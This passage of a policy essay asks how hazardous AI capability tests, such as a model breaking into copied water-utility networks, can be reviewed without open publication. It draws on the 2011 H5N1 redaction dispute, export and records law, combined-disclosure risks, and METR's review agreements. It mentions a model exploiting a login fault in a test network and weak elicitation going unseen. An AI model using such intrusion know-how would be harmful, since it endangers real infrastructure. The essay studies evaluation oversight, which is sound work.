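| Sequestered networks | Everyone: the score of twelve | Contamination without a total blackout | The test's owner may overlook its errors |
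| Reporting template | Everyone: the rule, the tools, the threshold, and the scores of three and twelve | Weak elicitation that nobody can see | Readers have to believe the report |
| Independent reader | Reader: the full report. Everyone: a verdict on the cuts | Suspicion that cuts hide embarrassment | Omissions, and dependence on access |
| Cleared assessors | Assessors: all twenty networks. Agency: a classified report | The agency checking its own work | The public learns little |
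| Enclave or fingerprints | Everyone: the codes or a signed score. Inspectors: five invented networks | Doubt about whether the tester changed the test | A badly designed test still passes |
| Release after a delay | Everyone: invented networks on retirement, copied ones after repair | Permanent loss of peer review | Errors last until publication |

Each arrangement has a gap, but the tester can use several at once. Suppose she publishes the rules and a completed template, opens five randomly chosen networks, lets a cleared team examine the three dangerous ones, and releases everything on a schedule. Outsiders could then find most of the faults they would find in an open test, while attackers would learn almost nothing useful. A defender of premise 4 would have to show that this combination fails, which is much harder than finding a gap in each arrangement.

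Access to the three copied networks still has to be limited to a small, vetted group until the companies repair the flaws. Premise 4 is therefore roughly true of those three networks, but false of the other seventeen, the scores and the rules. The cleared team would work in a closed venue, but only a small part of the evaluation would have to take place there.

### The bird flu papers

People with the power to set up such an arrangement may fail to do so in time. The best-known attempt to publish a redacted account and share the rest privately involved two papers on influenza.

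H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a modified virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both projects. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*, while Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

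The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never recommended holding back part of a paper before. The board had no power to enforce its advice, but the government agreed with it and promised to find a way to give the details to people who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said his journal's response would depend heavily on that plan.

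The researchers also needed the plan because health officials in countries with infected poultry might want to know which mutations to look for, and other laboratories wanted to test vaccines and drugs. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research to allow time for discussion. The pause lasted about a year.

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, many of them flu specialists. They concluded that publishing the complete papers after a delay would do more for public health than quickly publishing partial ones. They also thought redaction was unworkable for these two papers, since nobody could quickly set up a system for distributing the redacted details under so many national and international laws.

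The American board met again at the end of March. Its members received revised versions of the papers, heard from both scientists and attended a closed briefing by intelligence officials. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish the main content of Fouchier's. The majority now thought the information would not immediately enable anyone to cause a catastrophe, and that it could help with flu surveillance. Fouchier had also made clear that no ferret had died after catching his virus through the air. The government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, with the methods included.

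One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the March agenda and speakers to produce that result. The members probably changed their position both because they saw the hazard differently and because there was no way to share redacted details, though it is hard to say how much each reason mattered. Without a private channel, the choice was between publishing everything and withholding useful information from nearly everyone.

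### Why nobody built the channel

American policy had no ready category for research that was neither secret nor public. In 1985, after a long argument about whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from American university research, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires controlling those results, the government is supposed to classify them. Otherwise it may not restrict them unless a statute allows it.

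The directive did not forbid the board's plan, because the journals could still redact papers voluntarily. But it left the government with no established category between public and classified for the redacted details. Classifying them would have been awkward, because the rules bar officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. In addition, one of the laboratories was Dutch, and editors, reviewers and colleagues had already read the papers. Most of the foreign health officials who needed the details could not have obtained American clearances.

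Export law made private sharing harder. American export rules generally exempt published research, but details that researchers agreed to withhold could lose that exemption. Kawaoka might then have needed a licence to send them to a laboratory abroad, or even to show them to a foreign colleague in Wisconsin. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his full paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

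If NIH had kept the details and distributed them itself, anyone could have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court's March 2011 decision in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* had narrowed an exemption that agencies had used to withhold sensitive but unclassified material, so officials could not be sure of keeping the details private.

Deciding who qualified would also have been politically difficult. Indonesia had stopped sharing its H5N1 samples in 2007, complaining that other countries used them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO members had agreed on a new system for sharing samples and benefits only in May 2011. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian strain, so an American list of approved readers might have left out scientists in the country the virus came from.

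### Whether AI tests face the same obstacles

Withholding details is legally easier for most AI evaluations. A company's own tests are not federally funded fundamental research, and nobody expects the company to publish every detail. Companies and agencies already share test material under contracts, and smartcard laboratories have exchanged attack methods privately for years. But a university group that found a powerful elicitation method on a federal grant would be in much the same position as Kawaoka, and would have to rely largely on its own judgement about what to leave out.

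The Freedom of Information Act is also less of a problem because it exempts confidential commercial information, which covers much of what developers give to testers. DualChem came out of a cooperative research and development agreement, which lets an agency protect commercially valuable results of the joint work for up to five years. Neither protection covers a hazardous but unclassified method that government staff develop themselves and that has no commercial value. Even so, officials found several grounds for withholding all 60 pages of records about the frontier-model review.

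Export controls could still obstruct AI testing, because the teams are international. Most prompts and scoring programs are probably not on any control list, but some attack tools and weapons-related details are. A tester who wanted help from Britain's AISI might need legal advice first. An agency could prepare by getting a general licence for named partners before it has a dangerous file to share.

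The biggest difference is probably how many people need the details. Flu laboratories and health ministries in dozens of countries had some claim to the H5N1 details, but only the testers, the developer, a cleared review team and three water companies need the copied networks. That might be thirty or forty people, and the need for secrecy ends once the companies have repaired their systems. A biology test that found a new way to make a dangerous pathogen would be much more like the H5N1 case, since vaccine makers and health officials abroad might need the information and nobody could repair the flaw.

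### When harmless pieces add up

A defender of closed venues can object that several safe disclosures may be dangerous together. Suppose 1,000 combinations of product and flaw could match one of the copied networks. The tester reveals that the network imitates a water system, the developer mentions that its model got in through a login fault, and a government notice urges users of one manufacturer's equipment to check their settings. If each remark rules out nine tenths of the remaining possibilities,

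1,000 × 0.1³ = 1

combination is left. All three writers may have checked their own text carefully.

The US Census Bureau found that it could use its published tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct exact records of age, sex, race, ethnicity and location for 46 per cent of the population. Some demographers think chance explains a large part of those matches, but the bureau was concerned enough to change how it protected the 2020 results.

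One office could keep a list of everything published about each hazardous AI test task and check new releases against it. The office would not control what a developer or a journalist writes, so descriptions of the three copied networks should stay very general until the repairs are complete. This concern is much weaker for the invented networks, because the clues don't describe a real system.

Officials can also abuse the argument that harmless facts become dangerous when combined, since almost any fact might be part of such a combination. The law professor David Pozen warned in 2005 that courts were letting agencies use this "mosaic" theory to withhold information on speculative grounds. A judge or cleared reader should at least ask an official which facts could be combined and what an attacker could then do.

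### When the reader loses access

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's reviews or veto their publication. Anthropic did not use the veto, and the only redaction in the Opus 4.6 review was one rephrased point about changes in training. METR could tell people throughout that it was doing the review, so a veto would have been noticeable.

METR negotiated different terms for a wider assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, but they could leave silently at any time before approving the use of their private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to keep good relations with the companies. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that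 mattered little to its main conclusions. Companies could also have interesting details removed without readers being told, unless METR thought the cut was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

These were reasonable compromises for a pilot, and METR wants clearer disclosure standards next time. But a company's unannounced exit damages readers' trust more than a visible veto, because companies with bad results can leave and the public will see only those that stayed. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but money doesn't give it a right to see a model.

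Cleared research centres would not depend on developers for funds, but they would depend on the Defense Department for assignments. Developers could also still decline voluntary tests. An agency that disliked a centre's findings could send the next model to another centre, or to none, and if the assignment was classified, nobody outside would know about the change.

An outside reader could negotiate protections before starting work. The company or agency would announce the review and its expected completion date, and agree that the reader may say publicly if the review ends early. It would have to give a reason for each cut, and the reader could report any disagreement without revealing the passage. For government tests, Congress could write these terms into law and give assessors contracts lasting several years, so that officials could not quietly replace them after an unwelcome result.
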